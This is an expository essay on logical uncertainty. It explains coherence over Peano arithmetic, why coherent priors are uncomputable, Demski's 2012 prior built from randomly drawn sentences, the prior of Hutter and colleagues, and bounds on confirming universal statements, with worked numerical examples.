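# Demski's priors over logical sentences and the failures found in early attempts

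## What it means to give a mathematical sentence a probability

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts, rather than about the world. For example, someone can know the definition of π without knowing whether its 10^100th decimal digit is a 7. In 2012, Abram Demski proposed measuring this uncertainty by building theories out of randomly chosen sentences. A small literature in logic and probability has since tried to work out which probabilities a reasoner should give to unproved sentences, and whether any procedure can produce them.

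For the digit of π, most people would say 1/10. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, notes that this is odd, since the digit is fixed, not random. Mathematicians also haven't proved that π is normal in base 10, which would guarantee that 7 turns up a tenth of the time in the long run. The support for 1/10 is that each digit appears about equally often among those computed so far, and nothing known about π gives a reason to treat 7 differently at that place. Someone who bet at even odds on a 7 for one far digit after another would steadily lose money, so long as the later digits followed the same pattern. Mathematicians reason similarly about primes. Before any test divisions, a reasonable guess for the chance that a large number N is prime is 1/ln N, or about 1 in 230 for N near 10^100.

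A sentence can have a probability even if its truth or falsity is already fixed. Hosni and Landes (2023), in *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability*, recall the mathematician Émile Borel's remark that it makes perfect sense to be uncertain about a coin that has been tossed but not yet seen. Looking at the coin gives the reasoner new information, whereas a digit of π already follows from a definition the reasoner has and only needs to be calculated. Ordinary probability theory handles the unseen coin well but the digit badly, and explaining why requires some vocabulary from logic.

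### Sentences, theories and proofs

A sentence is a formula that expresses a complete claim, with no variable left open. "For every x there is a y greater than x" is a sentence of arithmetic. "x is greater than 3" is not, because it is neither true nor false until x has a value. A theory is a set of sentences taken as a starting point. The theory that matters most here is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms describe 0, the successor operation (which takes each number to the next), addition and multiplication. PA also includes the principle of induction, by which a property that holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, holds of every number.

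A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule of logic. For example, 1 + 1 = 2 has a short proof in PA, where 1 is S0, 2 is SS0, and S means successor. The addition axioms give S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0) and S0 + 0 = S0, so the sum is SS0. A sentence with a proof is a theorem. A sentence such as 0 = 1 is refutable because its negation is a theorem, and a sentence is undecidable if the theory proves neither it nor its negation.

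Kurt Gödel found the first undecidable sentences by noticing that proofs are finite strings of symbols, so they can be coded as numbers and studied within arithmetic. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* describes the key step, a formula of arithmetic that holds of a number exactly when the sentence with that code has a proof in PA. This formula can be used to write a sentence of arithmetic expressing the consistency of PA, namely that PA does not prove 0 = 1. If the axioms of PA are true of the natural numbers, PA neither proves nor refutes this sentence.

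By contrast, PA either proves or refutes the claim that the digit of π is a 7, because a program can compute the digit and a record of its run translates into a proof in PA. That proof is too long for anyone to carry out.

### Coherence and logical omniscience

*Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) adopts four rules for assigning probabilities to sentences. An assignment P that obeys them is called coherent. Relative to a theory such as PA, the rules are as follows.

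1. If the theory proves A, then P(A) = 1.
2. If the theory refutes A, then P(A) = 0.
3. If the theory proves that A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B).
4. P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B).

Two provably equivalent sentences imply each other, so rule 3 gives them the same probability. Since "A or not A" is a theorem and "A and not A" is refutable, rule 4 gives P(A) + P(not A) = 1.

The logician Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that every coherent assignment corresponds to a weighted mixture of the theory's complete and consistent extensions, as *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) explains. Each extension settles every undecidable sentence without contradiction. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the extensions that contain it.

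Extensions of PA disagree about undecidable sentences, such as the consistency of PA, so a coherent reasoner can give these sentences intermediate probabilities. All extensions agree about the theorems. If the 10^100th digit of π is in fact a 4, then every coherent assignment over PA gives "it is a 4" probability 1 and "it is a 7" probability 0, so the sensible answer of 1/10 is incoherent. Coherence therefore requires logical omniscience, which means having already drawn every consequence of what one accepts. Garrabrant and Fallenstein's paper treats a coherent distribution as the state of knowledge one might reach after thinking forever.

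The rules have a respectable defence in terms of bets, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. Suppose ten tickets are on sale, one for each possible value of the digit, and the winning ticket pays 1. A reasoner who thinks each ticket is worth 1/5 will pay 2 for the full set and get 1 back, an obvious loss. A reasoner who values each at 1/10 avoids this loss because her prices add up to 1. She still breaks rule 2 nine times, and by the letter of the argument she accepts a certain loss whenever she buys one of the nine losing tickets. But only a bookmaker who has computed the digit can take advantage of her. Yuan concludes that immunity to every such bet is far too much to ask of someone who is not logically omniscient. That seems right, and it suggests separating the violations that are easy to spot from those that only a very long proof would expose.

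### No program is coherent over PA

No probability assignment that is coherent over PA is computable. An assignment P is computable if some program, given any sentence A and margin of error, always halts and outputs a fraction within that margin of P(A).

The proof relies on the fact that PA's theorems and refutable sentences are inseparable, meaning that no program always halts, answers "yes" to every theorem and answers "no" to every refutable sentence, even if either answer is allowed for all other sentences. Suppose there were such a program, D. Gödel's technique for self-reference yields a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to "D answers 'no' on input G". If D answers "yes" on G, PA can verify the run and prove that D does not answer "no". PA thereby refutes G, so D should have answered "no". If D answers "no", PA can verify that run too and thereby proves G, so D should have answered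 "yes". Both cases contradict the assumption about D, so no such program exists.

A computable coherent assignment would give us a program that separates theorems from refutable sentences, which is impossible. The program would compute a sentence's probability to within 1/4, then answer "yes" if the result is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. The result would be at least 3/4 for a theorem, whose probability is 1, and at most 1/4 for a refutable sentence, whose probability is 0. This argument uses only rules 1 and 2, and it still works if they are weakened slightly. For example, an assignment that gave every theorem at least 0.7 and every refutable sentence at most 0.3 would be uncomputable for the same reason.

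Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove the result differently. Given a coherent P, their procedure goes through all sentences in order and adopts either the sentence or its negation, whichever it first finds to have positive probability jointly with the earlier choices. At least one of the two always does. The adopted sentences form a complete consistent extension of PA. If P were computable, this extension would be too, which Gödel's theorem rules out. They also rule out a weaker alternative, a program whose estimates only rise towards the true probability. Such a program would give lower bounds for A and for "not A". Since the two probabilities sum to 1, a lower bound on one gives an upper bound on the other, so the assignment would be computable.

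### Computable in the limit

The remaining option is to approximate a coherent assignment. An assignment is computable in the limit if a program can output, for each sentence, an endless series of guesses that converges to the sentence's probability. This definition doesn't require knowing how close any guess is.

Coherent assignments of this kind exist. A simple one comes from going down a list of all sentences and accepting each unless it contradicts PA together with the sentences accepted so far. No program can do this directly, because no program can tell in general whether a contradiction is absent. But at stage n a program can search n steps for contradictions and provisionally accept the sentences that survive. The verdict on the first sentence changes at most once. After it has settled, the verdict on the second settles too, and so on down the list. Giving accepted sentences probability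 1 and the rest 0 yields a coherent assignment. Mercier and colleagues obtain intermediate values by running the construction from different starting assumptions and taking a weighted average.

Mercier and colleagues think convergence to coherence is worth very little, and write that "a miss here is as good as a mile". They compare it with large-sample statistics, where people also rely on limits but have theorems on how fast the error shrinks. No similar theorems are available here. Garrabrant and colleagues object more specifically that a program could repeatedly assign probability 0.99 to "the digit is a 7", switch to 0 once it computes the digit, and still count as converging to a coherent assignment. Convergence to coherence is therefore at best a minimum requirement, because beliefs that meet it can still be poor before they reach the limit, which is the period that matters for the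 digit of π.

### Two kinds of general claim

Sentences differ in how much a program can learn about them by checking cases. A Π1 sentence has the form "for all x, R(x)", where a program can check R(x) for each particular x. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is an example, and so is the consistency of PA ("for all x, x does not code a proof of 0 = 1"). If a Π1 sentence is false, a search through the cases eventually finds a counterexample, and PA refutes the sentence. If it is true, the search never ends, and there may or may not be a proof.

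A Π2 sentence has the form "for all x there is a y with R(x,y)", where R is again checkable. One example is the twin prime conjecture, that for every x there is a y greater than x such that y and y + 2 are both prime. If there were no twin primes beyond some x, a program looking for the next pair would run forever, and its failure so far would never prove that none exists. Checking cases therefore can't refute a false Π2 sentence the way it can refute a false Π1 sentence.

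### Weights and updating

Coherence constrains how probabilities fit together but leaves a huge range of assignments open. To pick one, a construction needs an initial weighting of sentences. The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many sentences and any equal positive weights would add up to infinity. The common choice is a length weight, written μ, which makes longer sentences less likely to come up in a random draw. A standard version sets μ(A) = 2^(−length of A), where length is measured in bits and the coding is chosen so that the weights sum to at most 1. A 20-bit sentence then has a weight of about one in a million, and a 30-bit sentence about one in a billion. Demski gets a similar effect from a random grammar that builds a sentence symbol by symbol. To number a variable, the grammar might give each of the ten digits a chance of 1/11 and stopping a chance of 1/11,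 so that the subscript 407 comes up with probability (1/11)^4, or 1 in 14,641.

Length weights are a starting point for a prior, but they are not themselves coherent. A short theorem and a long equivalent of it have very different weights, though coherence requires both to have probability 1. The weights also depend on notation, since a claim that is short in one language may be long in another.

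Bayesian conditioning is the standard way to revise probabilities on learning that some sentence B is true. The new probability of A is P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B), if P(B) is above 0. The philosopher David Corfield gives a mathematical example in a comment on Yuan's essay. You have worked out a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and you are 50% sure of it. A friend tells you that when you set the height to 0, your formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. A correct formula must pass this test. If you had given probability 0.1 to the formula being wrong but still passing, your confidence rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%.

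We would want a mathematician to respond this way, but a coherent reasoner could not. It is a theorem that the formula passes the test, so she gave that statement probability 1 from the start, and conditioning on it changes nothing. She can learn only from sentences that her theory leaves open. For example, if she accepts PA and then comes to believe that PA is consistent, conditioning removes all the extensions according to which PA is inconsistent, and her other probabilities may change. A sentence with probability 0 stays at 0 whatever she learns, which is why Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, want a prior to give nonzero probability to whatever might turn out true.

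### Gaifman's two proposals

Later work uses two of Gaifman's ideas. The first, from 1964, concerns the quantifier "for all". Coherence ensures that "for all x, S(x)" is no more probable than any finite conjunction of its instances, because the universal sentence implies each instance. It does not ensure that the universal sentence is as probable as all its instances together. For example, PA proves of each particular number that it does not code a proof of 0 = 1, so every instance of the sentence "PA is consistent" has probability 1. Yet a coherent assignment can give the sentence itself probability 0, by putting all its weight on extensions of PA that prove PA inconsistent. The Gaifman condition rules this out by requiring that P(for all x, S(x)) equal the limit, as n grows, of P(S(0) and S(1) and ... and S(n)). Since 0, 1, 2 and so on are all the numbers there are, a claim about every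 number should be no stronger than its instances together. Mercier and colleagues show that the condition follows if one considers only interpretations in which every object is named by one of these numerals. Over PA, however, an assignment that satisfies the condition cannot be computed even in the limit.

The second idea, meant for a reasoner who cannot follow every proof, is to require consistency only within a limited set of sentences. Gaifman (2004) proposed it in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements*. For the digit of π, the set might contain the ten sentences "the digit is 0" to "the digit is 9", along with whatever one can build from them using "and", "or" and "not". If the reasoner also knows that exactly one of the ten is true, she can give each of them 1/10 without breaking any rule within the set, because the computation that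 would refute nine of them involves a vast number of sentences outside it. If the set is expanded to include the axioms and every step of the computation, consistency forces one of the ten sentences to 1 and the others to 0. The requirement does not determine which set a reasoner should use, or how her probabilities should change as the set grows.

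## 2012: Demski's prior from randomly chosen sentences

Gaifman's limited sets leave open where a reasoner's probabilities should come from. Demski addressed that question in a paper for the 2012 conference on Artificial General Intelligence. He wanted a prior, an assignment of probabilities that a reasoner holds before seeing any evidence and then revises by conditioning. Ray Solomonoff had already devised a very general prior for sequences of bits, and Demski first considered whether it would also work for logical sentences.

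### Why Solomonoff's prior doesn't work for sentences

Solomonoff's prior, written M, comes from feeding coin flips to a universal computer, a machine that can run any program. The machine prints a string of bits, which may stop or go on forever. M(x) is the chance that the output begins with the string x. Random input is more likely to start with a given short program than with a given long one, so M favours strings that have short programs.

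M is attractive because of a property called multiplicative dominance. For any computable probability distribution Q over bit sequences, there is a single constant α above 0 such that M(x) > αQ(x) for every string x. Someone who starts from M therefore needs at most a fixed amount of extra evidence to reach any conclusion they would have reached from Q.

To apply M to logic, we can number all the sentences and let the nth bit be 1 if sentence n is true and 0 if it is false. A reasoner who accepts some set of sentences Σ, such as the axioms of PA, conditions M on the bits for those sentences being 1. The probability of any other sentence is then the probability that its bit is 1.

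Demski rejects this approach because M contains no information about what the bits stand for. Let sentence 40 be the twin prime conjecture and sentence 41 its negation. After the reasoner conditions on bit 40 being 1, M still leaves some chance that bit 41 is also 1. With enough examples, M might come to predict that such pairs of bits differ, but coherence requires the chance that both are 1 to be exactly 0 from the start. Coherence requires the same certainty about every other consequence of Σ.

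He also points to a problem with order. The programs behind M print their bits in order and can't change them afterwards. A search for proofs will eventually reach every consequence of Σ, but it may reach sentence 5,000 long before sentence 40. If sentence 40 has no proof, the search never reaches a point that rules one out. A program that searches until it settles bit 40 may run forever, and one that guesses the bit may contradict Σ. By the inseparability argument above, no program can print the bits in order and get every theorem and every refutable sentence of PA right.

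Demski considers what happens if one removes only the restriction on order. Programs now print pairs consisting of a location and a bit, so that (40, 1) sets bit 40 to 1, and the pairs can come in any order. This raises the question of what to do with a program that prints (40, 1) and later prints (40, 0). He lists three options, each of which gives a different prior:

- M′1 uses the earliest pair for each location and ignores later ones.
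- M′2 throws out a program as soon as it prints conflicting pairs, so that it contributes nothing to any probability.
- M′3 uses the latest pair for each location. A program that keeps changing its answer forever contributes nothing at that location.

M′1 dominates M, since printing in order is one way of printing in any order. M′2 dominates M′1, because a filter that blocks second answers can keep any program from conflicting with itself. M′3 dominates M′2, because a program that flips its answer at every location forever has the same effect as one that is thrown out. Demski conjectures that none of these relations holds in reverse. Although M′3 dominates the others, earlier work by Jürgen Schmidhuber implies that no program can approximate it.

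None of the three fixes the first problem. A program in M′2 can set the bits for both a sentence and its negation to 1 without conflict, because the two bits are at different locations. Demski concludes that the three are better thought of as alternative priors for sequences, and that a prior for theories needs consistency built into how it generates them.

### Building a theory at random

Demski's own construction draws sentences from the language of first-order logic, which has "and", "or", "not", equality, quantifiers over objects, and infinitely many predicate and function symbols. It draws them using a length weight μ, such as the one his random grammar produces.

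1. Start with an empty theory.
2. Draw a sentence at random according to μ, independently of all earlier draws.
3. If the sentence contradicts the sentences accepted so far, taken together, discard it. Otherwise add it to the theory.
4. Return to step 2, and continue without end.

P(A) is the probability that A ends up in the theory. Since the theory starts empty, "provable" here means provable by logic alone. To get a prior relative to PA, one can put the axioms of PA into the theory before the first draw. The process would then discard "0 = 1" whenever it came up. It would accept the twin prime conjecture if the conjecture came up before anything that contradicted it, and would then discard every sentence that implied there were only finitely many twin primes.

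The process never ends, but it settles each sentence after finitely many draws. At every stage, at least one of A and "not A" is consistent with the theory so far, because a theory that contradicts both is itself inconsistent. So until one of them is added, each draw has a probability of at least the smaller of μ(A) and μ(not A) of adding one. The chance that the theory contains neither after n draws therefore approaches 0 as n grows, and with probability 1 a run produces a complete and consistent theory. Gaifman had shown that any coherent assignment is a weighted mixture of such theories, and Demski's process is one way of choosing the weights.

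Short sentences have an advantage because they tend to be drawn before anything has ruled them out. A consistent sentence A has probability at least μ(A), since it may be the first one drawn. Hahn requires this of a good prior in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, arguing that a reasoner shouldn't give a negligible probability to anything that might turn out true. He also adapts the process to a reasoner who considers only a finite set of sentences. His version draws from that set with probabilities proportional to 2^(−length), skips any sentence that the earlier draws already imply, and stops when no sentences are left.

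### Why the prior is coherent

Demski proves that P obeys the four rules of coherence. The proofs all use the facts that the theory is consistent at every stage and that any sentence with positive weight will keep being chosen.

Rule 2, that refutable sentences have probability 0, holds because the process discards a refutable sentence every time it draws one.

For rule 1, suppose A is provable. Then A can't contradict any consistent set of sentences, so the process accepts A the first time it comes up. The chance that A has not come up in n draws is (1 − μ(A))^n. For a sentence with weight 1/1,000, this is about 37% after 1,000 draws and about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000. The chance tends to 0 as n grows, so P(A) = 1.

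Rule 3 says that P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B. Once A is in the theory, anything that contradicts B would also contradict A, so the process can never rule B out and will accept it when it is drawn. The process also can't have ruled B out before adding A, because A would then have been inconsistent with the theory too. Every theory that contains A therefore also contains B, except in cases with total probability 0. By the same reasoning, a finished theory contains all of its logical consequences.

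Rule 4 is P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B). If the theory contains A or contains B, then by the argument for rule 3 it contains the sentence "A or B". Conversely, if it contains "A or B", it can't contain both "not A" and "not B". Since it contains every sentence or its negation, it must contain A or contain B. So P(A or B) is the chance that at least one of the two sentences gets in. A similar argument shows that P(A and B) is the chance that both get in. The rule holds because adding P(A) to P(B) counts twice the runs in which both sentences get in.

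### A toy case with five sentences

We can compute the prior by hand if the pool is small enough. Let p and q be two sentences with no logical connection, and let the process draw from p, "not p", q, "not q" and "p and q", each with probability 1/5. Since "p or q" isn't in the pool, its probability here is the chance that the finished theory implies it.

Suppose the first draw is p. The process will then discard "not p", and drawing p again changes nothing. The next draw that matters is equally likely to be q, "not q" or "p and q". Two of these three make q true, so q has probability 2/3 in this case. If the first draw is instead "not p", the process will discard both p and "p and q", leaving q and "not q" with probability 1/2 each. The other cases work the same way.

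| First draw | p true | q true | both true | at least one true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| not p | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| q | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| not q | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| p and q | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | **19/30** | **19/30** | **7/15** | **4/5** |

The average of each column is the probability under the prior. These probabilities satisfy the addition rule, because 19/30 + 19/30 and 4/5 + 7/15 both equal 19/15.

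The example also shows how the prior allows a reasoner to learn. If the pool had contained only p, q and their negations, each would have had probability 1/2, and learning p would not have changed the probability of q. With "p and q" in the pool, the probability of q given p is (7/15) / (19/30) = 14/19, or about 74%, up from 63%. Learning p raises the probability of q because a single draw of "p and q" adds both. In the full prior, universal sentences have the same effect on a larger scale, because one draw of "for all x, S(x)" settles every instance.

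The probability of q depends on whether the reasoner starts with p as an axiom or learns it later as evidence. Putting p into the theory before the first draw gives q a probability of 2/3, while conditioning on p gives 14/19. The two differ because conditioning includes all the runs in which p ended up true, and in some of those p was added through a draw of "p and q", which also makes q true.

### Estimating the prior by sampling

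No program can carry out the process exactly, because step 3 requires knowing whether a set of sentences is consistent. A perfect check would need a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a later post on a modified version of the prior, notes that the modified version needs one too.

Demski gives an algorithm that approximates P(A) by running the process many times with an imperfect check that gradually improves.

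1. Set a time limit t to 1, and start two counters, y for "yes" and n for "no", at 1 each.
2. Begin a run with an empty list. Draw a sentence, add it to the list, and search for a contradiction in the list for time t. If the search finds one, take the sentence off again.
3. Keep drawing until the list contains A or "not A". If it contains A, add 1 to y. Otherwise, add 1 to n.
4. Increase t by 1, clear the list and start another run.

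The estimate at any point is y/(y + n). It starts at 1/2 and approaches P(A) as the runs accumulate.

Demski argues for convergence by noting that every contradiction can be found in finite time, so runs with undetected contradictions become rarer as t rises, while consistent runs do not. A run of the program can be compared with an ideal run that uses the same random draws but checks consistency perfectly. With probability 1, the ideal run stops after finitely many draws, so it rejects only finitely many sentences. Once t is long enough to find the contradiction behind each of those rejections, the program's run rejects the same sentences. It rejects no others, because any contradiction it finds is real. The chance that the two runs differ therefore goes to 0 as t grows. The program still counts early runs, which had a poor check, but later runs outnumber them.

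In the toy case, suppose that for the first 1,000 runs the search is too short to see that "p and q" contradicts "not p". In those runs p and "not p" are equally likely to come up first, so about 500 of them count towards p. If the next million runs are accurate, about 633,333 of them count towards p. The overall fraction is then 633,833 out of 1,001,000, or 0.6332, compared with the correct value of 0.6333.

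With a small t, the list may contain a contradiction that the search has missed. The search might then find a contradiction every time, whether the program adds A or "not A", and the run might never end. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* avoids this problem by assuming that if its checker can find a contradiction both after adding φ to a set of sentences and after adding "not φ", it can find one in the set itself in the same time. Another remedy would be to abandon runs that exceed a maximum length that grows with t.

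The prior is therefore computable in the limit, but as with anything computable only in the limit, nobody can tell how close the estimate is. The approximation is also slow, because a sentence with a weight of one in a million takes about a million draws to come up, and each draw requires another search through a longer list. Conditioning in the obvious way, by keeping only the runs that agree with the evidence, is even slower. If the evidence consists of 30 unrelated facts, each with probability 1/2, only about one run in a billion will agree with all of it. Hahn raises a similar concern even for a finite set of sentences, where the prior is computable but there seems to be no quick way to compute or update it.

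### What the estimates are worth along the way

The exact prior is of limited use for studying logical uncertainty. Because it is coherent, it gives each claim about the 10^100th digit of π a probability of 0 or 1 relative to PA. Only the approximations can give probabilities in between. According to Demski, if a sentence has a proof that is too long to find in time t, an approximation treats it exactly like a sentence with no proof and bases its probability on how well it fits the evidence, given the logical connections the search can find in that time.

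Demski borrows Gaifman's example of the mathematician Marin Mersenne, who mistakenly believed that 2^67 − 1 is prime. Together with his other beliefs about multiplication, this belief implied that 0 = 1. The exact prior over PA gives "2^67 − 1 is prime" probability 0. An approximation that doesn't search long enough to find a factor would accept the sentence in some runs and reject it in others, which seems like a reasonable description of Mersenne's position.

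*Top-Down and Bottom-Up Logical Probabilities* describes a version for limited resources. It picks a finite set of sentences and starts the theory with some axioms. It then draws sentences at random from the set, favouring shorter ones, and gives each only a brief consistency check. It continues until it has accepted or rejected every sentence in the set, and repeated runs give the probabilities. For the digit of π, suppose the set consists of the ten sentences "the digit is 0" to "the digit is 9", and the axioms imply that exactly one of them is true. If the check is too brief to compute the digit, the process accepts whichever sentence it draws first. The ten sentences have the same length, so each has probability 1/10.

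The answer of 1/10 is sensible, but it comes from the equal lengths of the ten sentences. A better reason would be the frequency of each digit among those already computed. If the sentence for 7 were one bit shorter than the others, it would have twice their weight and a probability of 2/11. This dependence on length causes trouble in a case Paul Christiano raised the following year, in which a reasoner learns that 90% of a long list of sentences are true.

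Demski also considers a universal sentence, "for all x, S(x)", that follows from what the reasoner accepts but whose proof is too long to find. He expects its probability to rise as the reasoner finds more instances to be true. For a coherent assignment, this follows from conditioning. The universal sentence implies its instances, so its probability given the first n of them is its prior probability divided by their joint probability. If it starts at 5% and the first instance has probability 50%, it rises to 10% once that instance turns out true. If the first two instances have a joint probability of 30%, it rises to about 17% once the second also turns out true. However, the approximations obey the probability rules only roughly, and Demski says the claim can't be made precise without further assumptions about how the approximation works.

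Demski does not present the prior as a full solution to logical omniscience. He also admits that the probability of a universal sentence need not go to 1 as true instances accumulate indefinitely.

### A conjectured link to M′2

Demski also compares his prior with priors that use programs. To do this, he must turn his prior over sentences into a prior over bit sequences. Let f1 be the sequence to predict, and let f2 and f3 be the functions that put a 0 and a 1, respectively, at the front of a sequence. The claim that the sequence begins with 0011 is then the sentence f1 = f2(f2(f3(f3(f4)))), where f4 is the unknown remainder. The probability of a string is the probability of the corresponding sentence.

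Demski conjectures that the resulting prior is exponentially equivalent to M′2. A prior P exponentially dominates a prior Q if there are positive constants α and β such that P(x) > αQ(x)^β for every x, and two priors are exponentially equivalent if each dominates the other in this sense. Exponential dominance is weaker than multiplicative dominance because it allows P to need a constant multiple of the evidence that Q needs, rather than only a constant amount more.

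In one direction, the idea is that M′2 includes a program that reads its random input as a stream of sentences and prints every location and bit that follows from them. If the sentences contradict one another, the program will eventually print conflicting pairs, and M′2 will discard it. In the other direction, first-order logic can describe how any program works, and the description's length is proportional to the program's. If the description takes three times as many bits, a 100-bit program with weight 2^(−100) corresponds to a sentence with weight 2^(−300), the cube of the first. This is why Demski expects exponential rather than multiplicative dominance.

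He says the argument is too informal to be a proof, and its first half seems to have a gap. An endless stream of random sentences will almost certainly include a self-contradictory one, so M′2 would discard practically every run of the program described. Demski's process avoids this by discarding only the sentence that causes the contradiction and continuing, but no program can do that exactly. If a program read only finitely many sentences, some of its runs would survive, but someone would still need to show that those runs carry enough weight.

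### The prior of Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and Uther

Hutter and colleagues presented a different prior at a workshop in 2011 and published it in 2012. They list the properties they want, then show that some assignment of probabilities has them all. The probabilities should agree with what the reasoner already knows, permit consistent inference, and reduce to ordinary deduction when the known probabilities are all 0 or 1. They should also allow Bayesian learning from evidence and learning in the limit, including the confirmation of universal sentences, which Demski's prior doesn't fully provide.

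Their language is higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties and functions as well as objects. An interpretation specifies what objects there are and what each symbol refers to, and so makes every sentence true or false. They call an interpretation separating if, whenever two functions that the language can name differ, they differ at some object that the language can also name. As a result, whenever "for all x, S(x)" is false in a separating interpretation, there is a counterexample with a name.

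The construction itself is short.

1. List all the sentences that are true in at least one separating interpretation, as χ1, χ2, χ3 and so on.
2. For each χi, choose a separating interpretation in which it is true, and give that interpretation a mass of 1/(i(i + 1)). The masses are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, and they add up to 1.
3. Let P(A) be the total mass of the chosen interpretations in which A is true.

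Each interpretation obeys the rules of logic, so the weighted mixture is coherent. Every χi has a probability of at least 1/(i(i + 1)), because it is true in its own interpretation. Hutter and colleagues call an assignment Cournot if it gives every χi a positive probability, after Antoine Augustin Cournot's principle that an event of probability 0 will not happen. The mixture also satisfies the Gaifman condition, because in each interpretation a universal sentence is true exactly when all its named instances are.

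They prove that these two features are exactly what confirming universal sentences requires. The probability of "for all x, S(x)" given its first n instances is its prior probability divided by the joint probability of those instances. As n grows, this ratio goes to 1 if and only if the prior probability is positive and the joint probability converges to it. The Cournot property guarantees a positive prior probability for any universal sentence that is true in some separating interpretation, and the Gaifman condition guarantees the convergence.

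Hutter and colleagues illustrate this with an infinite sequence of ravens. Under their prior, the probability that all ravens are black approaches 1 as the reasoner sees more black ravens and no others. This fails under a prior that treats each raven's colour as a separate fair coin flip. After any number of black ravens, the next k are all black with probability only (1/2)^k, so the probability that every raven is black stays at 0. They conclude that a prior has to give weight directly to quantified sentences such as "all ravens are black", even if one only wants to use it for predictions about single ravens.

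Demski's prior gives positive probability to generalizations such as "all ravens are black", and this is enough to make its predictions about individual ravens converge to certainty. The probability that the first n ravens are all black can only fall as n grows, but it can't fall below the probability that all ravens are black, so it levels off above 0. The probability that the next raven is black, given that the first n are, equals the probability that the first n + 1 are all black divided by the probability that the first n are, and this ratio goes to 1.

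The two priors differ on the universal sentence "all ravens are black". Suppose the language names the ravens 0, S0, SS0 and so on, and take the sentence "raven 0 is black, the raven after any black raven is black, and some raven is not black." First-order logic finds no contradiction here, because the non-black raven might be one that counting from 0 never reaches. Demski's process can therefore draw the sentence and accept it. In those runs, every named raven is black but "all ravens are black" is false. Observing black ravens, however many, doesn't count against those runs, so the probability of the universal sentence stays below 1 by some fixed amount. An axiom of induction that covered blackness would rule out the sentence with the non-black raven, but over PA other sentences would cause the same problem, such as "PA is inconsistent". The construction of Hutter and colleagues gives the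 sentence with the non-black raven probability 0, since it isn't true in any separating interpretation.

Hutter and colleagues consider the stronger requirement that every satisfiable sentence have positive probability. They show that it can conflict with the Gaifman condition, and they drop the requirement to keep that condition. Demski's prior meets the requirement for first-order logic, because any consistent sentence might be drawn first.

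They also allow for uncertain evidence, such as learning that p has probability 9/10. Among all the assignments that agree with this evidence, they choose the one with the smallest relative entropy from the prior, where relative entropy measures how far one distribution departs from another. When the evidence concerns a single sentence p, the new probability of another sentence q is a weighted average, with 9/10 of the weight on its probability given p and 1/10 on its probability given "not p". With the numbers from the toy case, q would get 9/10 × 14/19 + 1/10 × 5/11, or about 71%. When the evidence is certain, the method reduces to ordinary conditioning.

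However, their prior is seriously limited as an account of logical uncertainty, because it allows uncertainty about ravens but not about arithmetic. Suppose the reasoner accepts the axioms of arithmetic and the numerals name all the numbers. Every true equation between particular numbers then has a proof, and so has probability 1. By the Gaifman condition, a universal sentence whose instances all have probability 1 also has probability 1. An existential sentence is at least as probable as any of its instances. By applying these rules to increasingly complex sentences, we can show that every truth of arithmetic has probability 1 and every falsehood has probability 0. The prior therefore assigns probability 1 to the consistency of PA, and either 1 or 0 to the twin prime conjecture, depending on whether it is true.

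The construction also does little to determine which probabilities are sensible before the limit. If q is first on the list, the interpretation chosen for it has mass 1/2, and that interpretation assigns a truth value to every other sentence. "p and q" therefore has a probability of at least 1/2 if p is true in that interpretation, and "q and not p" does if p is false. Nothing in the construction favours choosing one interpretation over the other. Hutter and colleagues recommend the result as a good prior "at least asymptotically".

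There is also no obvious way to compute the prior. The interpretations after the first 99 have a total mass of only 1/100, so the first 99 would determine every probability to within 0.01. But choosing them would require knowing which sentences are true in some separating interpretation, and no program can decide that. Computing the probabilities would also require knowing which sentences are true in each chosen interpretation, which for arithmetic means knowing all the truths about numbers. For this reason, Hutter and colleagues say that a reasoning agent that uses the prior is fictitious, and they leave the search for approximations as an open problem. *Logical Induction* (2016) calls their distribution "quite desirable" but reports that it "admits of no computable approximation", based on a proof that Will Sawin and Demski found in 2013.

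## 2013: The limit on learning universal statements

Sawin and Demski found their proof while looking for a way around a weakness in Demski's prior. Demski had admitted in 2012 that the probability of a universal sentence need not go to 1 as true instances accumulate. Yet a participant in a 2013 workshop described his prior as able to learn universal generalizations, such as "S(x) holds for every odd x". Both statements are correct, because the prior can assign each instance a probability close to 1 while the probability of the universal sentence stays a fixed amount below 1.

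### How much the instances can surprise

Let U be the sentence "for all x, S(x)", and suppose its prior probability is 2^(−20), or about one in a million. U implies each of its instances, so the probability that the first n instances are all true is at least 2^(−20), however large n is.

The surprise of an event with probability p is log2(1/p) bits. A fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit, and a certain event has none. If we add the surprise at S(0), the surprise at S(1) given S(0), and so on, the total is the surprise at the whole batch. That total cannot exceed 20 bits.

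A reasoner who sees every instance come true can therefore assign the next one a probability of 1/2 or less at most 20 times. Assigning 0.9 to an instance that turns out true adds a loss of about 0.15 bits, so the reasoner can assign 0.9 or less at most 131 times. For 0.99, the maximum is 1,379 times. So confidence in the next instance tends to 1, but the bound doesn't limit how long this takes. The last of those 1,379 occasions might come after a billion instances.

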